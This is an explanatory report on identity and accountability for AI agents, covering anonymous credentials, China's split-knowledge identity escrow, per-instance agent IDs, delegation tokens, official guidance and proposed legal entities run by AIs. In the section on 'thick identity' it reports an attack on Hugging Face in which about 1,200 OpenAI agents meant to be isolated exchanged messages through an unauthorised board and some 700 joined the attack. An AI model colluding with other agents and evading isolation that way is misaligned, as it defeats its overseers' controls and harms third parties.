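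The airline therefore still needs a card network's record, a customer account or some other identification for purchases. It could accept anonymous credentials for searches and ask for identification at checkout. Rescorla and Barnes accept that anonymity may also make some patterns of abuse harder to detect, such as attempts to log in with stolen passwords. Neither their draft nor MoLE gives a court or a government a way to identify the visitor behind a credential, whereas China's planned system for agents would let the state lift anonymity.

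### Early drafts and no release date

By late August 2026, no IETF working group had adopted the MoLE architecture. It remained an individual draft, which expires on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. The IETF has opened a mailing list for MoLE outside its working groups. After the London workshop, the participants planned a side meeting in Vienna to seek wider feedback.

Schlesinger and colleagues say their protocols are not final, and the companion document meant to specify the new cryptography is incomplete. They have not settled how anchors and moderators should replace their keys, or how ACT's deductions and refunds should implement a moderator's policy. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft has not had significant security analysis.

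Some of the components are further along. The Privacy Pass working group has adopted a related credential called ARC, which allows parallel requests but has no built-in way to revoke issued credentials. ACT was on the group's agenda in May, according to IETF slides (2026). Cloudflare and Google were already exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents when Schlesinger presented it to the group in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*.

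Browsers would also need a new interface through which sites could issue and request credentials. Mozilla wants to develop it at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for browsers, but Mozilla's posts give no date for adding it to Firefox. Apple, whose Private Access Tokens already work on its devices, is not among the partners Cloudflare named.

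## China's national identity system for agents

With anonymous credentials such as MoLE's, a court cannot find the person behind an agent. China has built a national identity system that would also hide that person from websites but let the state find them. Each agent would hold a credential showing that it belongs to a verified person or company, without showing which one. This is a form of identity escrow, in which a third party holds someone's identity and releases it only under set conditions.

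Most public information about the system comes from a July 2026 paper by its designers, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The lead author, Yifan He, founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three authors each work for a different state body: the State Information Center (SIC), which owns most of the joint venture; CNNIC, the national internet registry; and a body that holds registration data on Chinese companies. The designers disclose these interests and are frank about the system's weaknesses, but outsiders can't check whether it works as they describe.

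### Binding an agent to its owner

The system builds on an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. Suppose a customer called Li Wei wants an agent that books flights.

1. Li opens SIC's app, which passes Li to the police ministry's service. The service verifies Li's identity, partly with a face scan.
2. The service sends SIC a reference number and confirms that it belongs to a real person, but doesn't give Li's name. SIC always gets the same number for Li, and any other organisation would get a different one.
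3. SIC issues Li a digital identifier. Li goes through these first three steps only once, however many agents Li later sets up.
4. Li installs SIC's connector software where the agent runs, and registers the agent's public key with SIC.
5. SIC issues a signed credential that links the public key to Li's identifier. It contains neither Li's name nor the reference number.
6. CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. Other software can use it to find the agent and its public key.

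A company goes through the same process, except that the companies register confirms its identity instead of the police ministry.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Police ministry | The reference number and Li's name | Any record of the agent |
| SIC | The reference number, Li's identifier, and the agent's key and address | Li's name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Any link to Li |
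| A website the agent visits | Proofs that the agent made certain requests | Li's name and the reference number |

The designers call this split-knowledge binding. They assume owners run their own agents on a phone, a computer or a private cloud server. They don't describe a hosted service like agent.example, so it is unclear whether the system would bind each user or only the company.

### From a stolen card to a name

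If Li's agent tries stolen cards at an airline that demands the credential, finding Li takes two links. The first connects the action to the agent. With every request, the agent's software creates a fresh proof from the credential, and the airline checks the proof and keeps it. The second link connects the agent to Li, and only a legal authority can establish it. The authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number for the agent, then orders the police ministry to look up that number:

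```
Airline's record:   payment attempt at 10:05  ->  agent li-travel@(registry)
SIC's record:       li-travel@(registry)      ->  reference 7F3K
Ministry's record:  reference 7F3K            ->  Li Wei
```

Neither agency can complete the trace alone, because SIC has no names and the police ministry has no record of the agent. Neither learns the other's information during the trace. The separation also limits the damage from a breach, since a thief who copied only one database couldn't link agents to names. The airline never receives the name, so it can't leak or sell it.

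### The argument for attribution

The designers argue that an injured party can get a legal remedy only if the harmful action can be reliably traced to a specific legal person. In their view, transparency, reputation and preventive limits can't replace this. Transparency lets people watch what an agent does, but if the agent is anonymous, they still have nobody to sue. A public reputation warns future customers but doesn't compensate those already harmed. Preventive limits, such as restricting what an agent may do, will always miss some harm, and the victims still need a remedy.

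This claim is right about lawsuits, and the designers limit it to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud and breach of contract. But victims can sometimes get their money back without a defendant, as cardholders do through chargebacks. Many harms websites complain about, such as excessive requests, are also too small to sue over.

The system also makes some of the other approaches harder to use. A website can ban Li's agent but not Li, who can register a new one without the old one's bad reputation. SIC can revoke the credentials of all Li's agents, but only when an authorised government agency asks. The agents would then fail at the next website that checks their credentials. The designers haven't settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

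Victims also depend on the state, because a customer cheated by an anonymous agent can't find out whom to sue unless an authority opens a trace. The designers defend this by pointing out that businesses could also exploit any private method of identifying an agent's owner.

### How much to record

A trace has to start from a recorded action, so someone must decide how often agents prove who they are. The designers describe four levels of detail, which would give the airline different records:

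| When the agent proves its identity | What the airline can show |
|---|---|
| Never | Nothing that identifies the agent |
| Once per session | That this agent connected |
| With each request | That this agent made each search and payment attempt |
| With each message as well | That this agent also sent each message within a session |

China's system uses a proof for each request at services that require one. More frequent proofs provide better evidence, but they also give each website a more detailed history of the agent. Because an agent has the same address everywhere, websites could also combine their records of it. Even without a name, an agent that books one household's medical appointments may reveal whose agent it is.

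The proofs don't disclose Li's identifier, so businesses can't use it to link Li's agents. SIC can still link the agents because they all share one reference number. Giving each agent a different number would prevent this, but would make it harder to revoke or trace all of one owner's agents together.

Also, if Li's agent starts helper agents that share its key, nobody can tell from the proofs which of them made a payment.

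### Two agencies of one state

The main objection, which the designers concede, is that the split between the two agencies is institutional, not cryptographic. They say Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. The rules require a valid legal order, but no technical control would block an improper order or prevent the state from identifying owners in bulk if the law allowed it.

Cryptography could provide a stronger barrier. In a threshold scheme, the link to the owner is encrypted and several key holders, say three out of five, must cooperate to decrypt it, so an order to only two of them would not reveal the owner. The designers accept that this would resist abuse better, but adopting it would have meant rebuilding the police ministry's national service, which already returns anonymous reference numbers. They add that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. That weakens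 the case for a threshold scheme in China but doesn't eliminate it, because each additional key holder could still refuse.

Abuse would also be hard to detect. Each agency can log its own part of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs, because it would then hold both halves of the secret. Nobody tells the owner that a trace has taken place. The designers say the system still needs an independent oversight body, regular reviews of who may request traces, and published statistics, partly because they worry that tracing could spread from serious crime to minor offences.

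The agencies have also worked together before. Biometric Update reported that the police ministry led an earlier identity scheme for people, RealDID, in cooperation with a blockchain network that SIC runs with two companies. The slides *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024) list Red Date as a co-developer of RealDID, alongside a company that the ministry wholly owns. These ties matter because owners' privacy depends on the two agencies not cooperating outside the legal process, though the ties don't show that anyone can combine the agent records.

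More broadly, the designers defend the system by arguing that no major country allows anonymous finance at scale, so any national system for agents will need some lawful way to identify owners. Even if that is true, it doesn't determine how easy identification should be.

### Straw owners and agents outside the system

A fraudster can pay or force somebody else to pass the face scan and register the agents. Tracing the agents then leads to that person instead of the fraudster. The designers expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems. One scan is enough for any number of agents, so a single recruit could supply a large operation. Requiring a new scan for each agent would make this more expensive, but it would also burden honest owners. Some honest people can't register because the scan fails to recognise them, which happens more often in some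 demographic groups than others.

Fraudsters can also avoid the system by using unregistered agents, because binding is voluntary under present law and websites may accept agents without credentials. The designers write that the connector ensures no agent can bypass the identity layer, but this can be true only at services that require a credential. AI vendors' logs might still make it possible to trace an unregistered agent to its owner.

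Foreign agents are also outside the system because no international agreement covers agent identities. The designers predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries.

### The European wallet

Users of the European Union's digital identity wallet hold their own credentials and decide which facts to reveal each time. A traveller could, for example, prove their age to an airline without revealing anything else.

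The designers see three problems with using this approach for agents. Users can choose to reveal nothing, which makes accountability voluntary. An agent that makes thousands of decisions can't ask its user about each one. And a court has no built-in way to identify a user who won't cooperate. The second problem looks manageable, since a user could approve a set of disclosures in advance, much as card networks let users set spending limits. Accountability is also voluntary in China's system for as long as owners can decline to register their agents. The two approaches differ on identifying uncooperative users, because Li can't withdraw from a trace once the agent is bound.

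They also criticise the wallet's privacy. EU law prohibits a credential's issuer from tracking its use without the user's permission. But the issuer's signature is the same every time the user presents a given credential, so an issuer that obtained a copy from the airline could recognise it and learn where the user had been. The disguised signatures in Privacy Pass avoid this problem. The critics have a rival design, and the main objection to it is similar, since both systems rely on law to prevent something that is technically possible.

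The designers would choose between the two by asking who threatens the owner more. If companies do, they favour hiding identities from companies and letting the state hold the link. If the state does, they favour user control. They say nobody should deploy escrow where courts can't credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to judge whether China's courts can, calling it a legal question beyond their expertise, so their paper can show how the system would work but not whether China should use it.

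### The planned launch and the national standard

The designers scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. There appears to be no press report of the launch and no published figure for the number of users. The designers have promised to report the numbers of agents, cases of misuse and traces after the launch, though they warn that government rules may force them to give ranges or withhold some figures. They have also committed not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, because it could mean that few people use the system.

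Other Chinese identity schemes for agents have made progress. In June 2026 China published its first national standard for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026. Its seven parts cover architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and tool use. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"* (2026) explains that a registration provider verifies each agent, opens an account for it and issues a unique code and credentials, which the provider can suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

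Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 identity codes at a conference in Beijing. The industry ministry's explanation describes registration providers that issue both codes and credentials and doesn't mention dividing an owner's identity between agencies, so these codes are not evidence that the split-knowledge system has launched.

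The standard is only guidance for now, but China's market regulator plans to make the identity-code rules mandatory at a suitable time, according to the Hong Kong news service 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). Owners could then have less choice about registering. The designers of the split-knowledge system say that their own assessment assumes voluntary binding and would have to be redone if the law made binding compulsory.

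The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, is running a separate trial network that registers agents, verifies their identities and helps them find each other. The trial began in Beijing and reached Xiamen on 18 September, with six applications connected there at launch, according to *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) from the state news site 新华网. In October the institute invited companies, universities and developers to apply for access, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

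Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* reports that eleven government bodies issued rules in November for a blockchain-based digital identity. The rules take effect on 1 March 2027. Registration is voluntary, and the police ministry verifies people through channels such as its identity service. The technology site IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》* (2026) adds that the rules encourage the use of these identities for agents and bar services from using identity checks to build marketing profiles. The registration process closely resembles the first steps of Li's, but neither article connects the rules to the split-knowledge system.

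No one has yet shown that an airline can use any of these schemes to check what an agent's user authorised. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but doesn't specify how to establish an agent's authority to act for a user, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. Other countries have the same gap. At a webinar on 11 November, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated national ID systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but said the means of confirming that a specific action is within an agent's authority was still "to be built", according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

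## Proposals for dividing the duties, from researchers and governments

In June 2024, when few people had used an AI agent, Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that every running AI system have its own ID. They compared it to an aircraft's tail number, which inspectors can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Researchers and governments have since tried to settle who would issue such IDs, who would check them and what else each party should do. Most of the results are non-binding advice.

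### An ID for each running agent

Under the proposal, an ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with an agent. Separate IDs avoid the problem in Cloudflare's Ezra example, where one client's misconduct counts against the rest, and they also set apart a session that an attacker has hijacked. The ID of the agent that books the flight to Oslo might look like this:

```
Identifier:    example-agent-2:session-48151
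System card:   (link to a description of the agent and its tests)
Incidents:     (link to past problems with this system)
Started by:    example-agent-2:session-48102
Has started:   no other agents
```

The list omits the user's name, which Chan and colleagues would attach only where the stakes are high. The operator could then show it only to the authorities.

The operator would issue the IDs, because it knows when a user opens a new session. A reloaded session would keep its ID, since its past incidents still matter, but a user can get around this by pasting the old conversation into a new session. A helper agent would get its own ID, linked to the agent that started it. Investigators could follow these links if, for example, a scammer's agent started helpers at several operators to make telephone calls.

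The airline also has to know that the ID belongs to the agent it is dealing with. The operator's signature shows who wrote the ID, but a thief could copy a genuine ID and attach it to another agent. Software therefore has to bind the ID to each message the agent sends.

Operators have little reason of their own to adopt IDs, so the proposal relies on pressure from others. A site could slow down agents without IDs or let agents with IDs skip its CAPTCHAs, and a government could require IDs for large payments. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, which encrypts web connections and became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. But a site did not risk being blocked by browsers for adopting HTTPS, whereas Amazon can use an agent's name to find and remove the agent. The researchers also want sites to keep serving agents without IDs,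 which protects users but weakens the pressure on operators.

### Certificates and separate entrances

In Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the ID becomes one part of a larger set of shared systems. Several of the others would affect websites directly:

- **Identity binding** links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it if the airline needed it for a legal claim.
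- **Certification** lets someone vouch for a fact about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its actions.
- **Agent channels** are separate entrances to a site. The airline could close its agent channel during an attack and keep serving people.

A certificate's reliability depends on the certifier. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks at all, and a 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A list of verified agents could become similarly unreliable if dishonest operators were the most eager to join and nobody checked whoever maintained the list.

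Agent channels, which offer a simpler entrance with higher request limits, would have attracted agents in January 2025, when they struggled with pages designed for people. Chan and colleagues warned that this advantage might not last. Muse and ChatGPT Agent now use ordinary shop pages, so a site operator who wants them to use a separate channel has to offer something better.

### A permission slip the airline can read

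An ID tells the airline which agent it is serving, but not what the user allowed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a separate signed permission. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many sites use to let people log in with an account from another company. For the Oslo booking it would work as follows:

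1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as the company behind their email account. The provider signs a user token that describes the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. An agent token describes the agent and can include its ID, abilities and limitations. The agent's operator could do this step automatically.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do.
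4. The agent shows the tokens to the airline, which checks them with the provider.

The delegation token might contain:

```
User:        (hash of the user token)
Agent:       (hash of the agent token)
May do:      search for and buy one flight to Oslo
Limit:       300 euros
Expires:     5 December 2026, 18:00
Revocation:  (web address where the airline can check for withdrawal)
Signature:   (the user's)
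```

Unlike Visa's protocol, the token shows the airline the limit, so the airline itself could refuse to sell the agent a ticket for 420 euros. But a seller that can see the limit has less reason to offer a ticket for 280 euros when it could charge 299. A zero-knowledge proof that the price is within the limit would avoid this problem but would require more computation.

Users also have to express what they want in a form that software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate a plain sentence into formal rules, which the user reviews. These rules work well for resources, such as the accounts, files or websites an agent may reach, but less well for tasks, such as choosing a sensible connection in Copenhagen. The agent could ask the user about doubtful cases, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

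The design handles a direct grant from one user to one agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that OAuth works well for one such grant but has no good way to track authority through a chain of them. If agent.example delegates the fare search to a specialist agent, which delegates the payment to another, each grant should be narrower than the last, but no standard in use lets the airline check that it is.

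### One fraudulent order, divided among the parties

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a more detailed division of labour. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI developers, government institutes and universities. One of the principles they agreed for agents is traceable identity, the ability to establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation. They assigned tasks under this principle to four kinds of party.

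Suppose a thief steals a customer's password for agent.example and tells the agent to buy a ticket with the card stored there. The operator, agent.example, uses agent software from one company and a model from another, and rents servers from a cloud platform. All of them do what the principle asks:

| Party | Task | Effect on this order |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supply verifiable facts about the model's origin and abilities, and signal major changes | None, because the model did as it was told |
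| Agent developer | Build the system that issues credentials, and let agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what | The proof names the customer's account, because the thief was logged in to it |
| Deployer (here the operator) | Set identity policies to suit the agent's use, and renew credentials when the agent or its model changes | It can match the order to the account and suspend it |
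| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to a trusted computing environment, so that stolen ones fail elsewhere | None, because the thief used the agent where it normally runs |

The operator can therefore find the account quickly, which is more than most airlines can hope for today. But several duties have no owner:

- **Checking the person.** No party has an explicit task of making sure that whoever gives the order is the account's owner. An operator might include this in its identity policies, or might not.
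- **Receiving the proof.** Websites do not appear in the division at all. Nobody asks the airline to check the agent's credential, keep a copy or report the fraud.
- **Answering the airline.** The operator has no deadline for responding to a report and no stated duty to respond, unlike an American telephone company that receives a traceback request.
- **Standing orders.** The thief could also tell the agent to buy a second ticket when the fare falls. If the customer changes the password the next day, somebody has to decide whether that order survives. The group treats permissions that outlast a session as a shared responsibility and leaves the policy to "organisations" in general.
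- **The loss.** Traceability doesn't determine who pays. That depends on the card networks' rules and on consumer law.

A separate principle on record-keeping helps with the investigation. Under it, agent developers should build logs of the agent's inputs, actions and results, and operators should protect the logs from tampering. If several companies' agents took part, whoever coordinates them should keep the records consistent. The airline still has no right to see the logs.

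### What the official work requires

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance, is responsible for this work. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to link its identity to a person's. They planned to focus on agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Their initial effort excluded "external agents from untrusted sources", which are the agents an airline's website has to deal with.

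Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, told FIDO's Authenticate conference that the agency received around 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached. Biometric Update reports that NIST then published a summary and decided to study consumer uses as well. In August, NIST described practices from the comments that worried it, including people giving agents their own login details, and observed that many were decades-old identity management problems.

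NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for identifying AI agents and controlling their access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have an identity separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide, and still invites comments on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term federal agencies must now use for AI). None of this binds operators, though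 the practice guide could influence what companies buy.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations extend identity management to agents, to track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. It also recommends that developers limit the tools each agent can use. This too is guidance, mainly useful to an organisation that already controls the agent.

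The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, started a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents on 9 July 2026, with backing from 54 governments. The group can't issue binding standards, but passes its reports to groups that write standards. Biometric Update lists meetings in Geneva in January 2027 and Dubai in May 2027, so any standard is unlikely to be finished soon.

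Because the World Bank advises governments on digital identity, it works with the group. Marie Eichholtzer rated national ID systems as strong and the check on an agent's authority as missing, with two other steps in between. Existing infrastructure can only partly establish on whose behalf an agent acts. Proof that someone may represent a company is weak and often rests on administrative records alone, so an airline could have trouble checking an agent that claims to book for an employer.

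Eichholtzer wants each grant of authority to record who gave it, who may act on it, what they may do and whether they can pass it on. A service could keep that record itself, look it up in an official register or accept a signed document from the agent. Finland already has such a register for people, Suomi.fi, which lets other services check in real time whether one person may act for another or for an organisation. A register gives up-to-date answers, but its operator learns about every enquiry. A signed document works without a connection, but the service needs another way to find out whether the user has withdrawn it.

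### Disclosure laws protect people, not web servers

Some laws already require disclosure of AI systems. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with one. Article 50's transparency duties take effect in August 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. If agent.example opens a chat with one of the airline's employees, the rule can protect that employee. If the agent only fills in the booking form, it isn't dealing with a person, and the rule as worded doesn't require it to disclose anything to the airline's server. Chan and colleagues add that telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't tell them which one.

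California's 2018 bot law applies only when someone uses a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An agent that buys a suitcase at the listed price does not deceive anyone in that way, even if its user-agent string identifies it as Chrome.

The United States had no federal law on AI identity in April 2026, and Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act covers what an agent's provider owes the consumer, but again not what it owes the website. The duty Amazon wants agents to observe therefore depends on its contract, and a site without such terms has even less to rely on.

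### Finding the human or finding the agent

Most of these proposals would connect an agent to a person or company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin identity" and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. They argue that the law will also need "thick identity", a way to tell AI agents apart as actors with stable goals of their own.

Their argument compares AI agents to employees. If a supermarket employee commits a murder, the law can hold the supermarket responsible for bad hiring or supervision, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the crime. People who use AI agents likewise can't foresee every decision an agent makes, and supervising it constantly would cancel the benefit of delegating. Where a careful owner could not have prevented the harm, punishing the owner achieves little. The law should therefore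 use penalties to deter the agent itself, which requires identifying the agent responsible.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that would be. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. According to Biometric Update, about 700 took part in the attack. With thin identity, Hugging Face could have traced the attack to OpenAI straight away, but it would still have been unclear whether to count the attacker as one agent, 700 or 1,200. The session-based IDs in Chan's 2024 proposal would have distinguished the agents in the records, but the law could not usefully penalise a session, because it is not a lasting actor.

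Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued, and its acts would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. An airline could trace a certified order to the A-corp's owners, which provides thin identity. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge would try to protect the A-corp's assets by sharing control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would have thick identity, meaning they would behave like single actors with something to lose.

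The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would instead ban businesses run by algorithms because, she argues, they would mostly serve criminals. The reply is that misconduct is easier to trace when an agent has a certificate and a registered owner than when it is anonymous. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so they would make both a condition of getting things agents need, such as computing power or access to American markets.

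The airline might still be unable to recover its loss from an A-corp with a valid certificate if the A-corp had spent its money. The owners could be liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Compulsory insurance or a minimum reserve could fix that, but would make A-corps too expensive for small users. Thin identity is the more urgent need for ordinary web traffic, because an airline that wants a refund needs to ask a person or company that can pay.

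### Cost, privacy and premature standards

Many companies don't yet give agents separate identities even internally. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations did so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys, which makes it hard to tell who did what. An ID requirement would be hardest to meet for people who run their own agents, since they have no operator to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get HTTPS certificates by automating the process. That would keep costs down, but a certificate that anyone can get automatically does little to identify the person behind it. Chan and colleagues would also limit ID requirements to activities with large effects, such as making big payments or contacting people, which would probably exclude buying a cheap flight.

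A more useful ID carries a greater privacy risk. Like any persistent identifier, it lets sites link an agent's visits. Advertisers could then try to influence the agent, and attackers could single out agents with access to valuable accounts. In the OpenID Connect design, the identity provider may also learn which sites the agent visits, because those sites check tokens with the provider. South and colleagues propose credentials that let an agent reveal only the facts a site needs. Keeping the user's name with an intermediary also helps, but Chan and colleagues do not specify who may ask for it or when, and users' privacy would depend on those rules.

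There is also a case for waiting. Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work. Most respondents to NIST preferred to adapt existing standards, but a smaller group wanted new ones. Otsuka and colleagues also favour new standards because, unlike people, agents lack stable bodies and legal standing, and anyone can copy them or change their behaviour with a new prompt. A standard that treats agents like human users could spread widely before its flaws became clear.

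Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security standards group, replies that agents are already acting without proof of identity or authority. Debora Comparin, co-chair of the focus group, wants to avoid repeating the history of digital identity for people, where national systems still work poorly together after years of effort. Each side has a point about a different kind of transaction. When a user sends a single agent to buy a plane ticket, existing standards already cover most of what the airline needs, and waiting mainly prolongs the confusion. But nobody yet knows how to standardise chains of agents from several companies.
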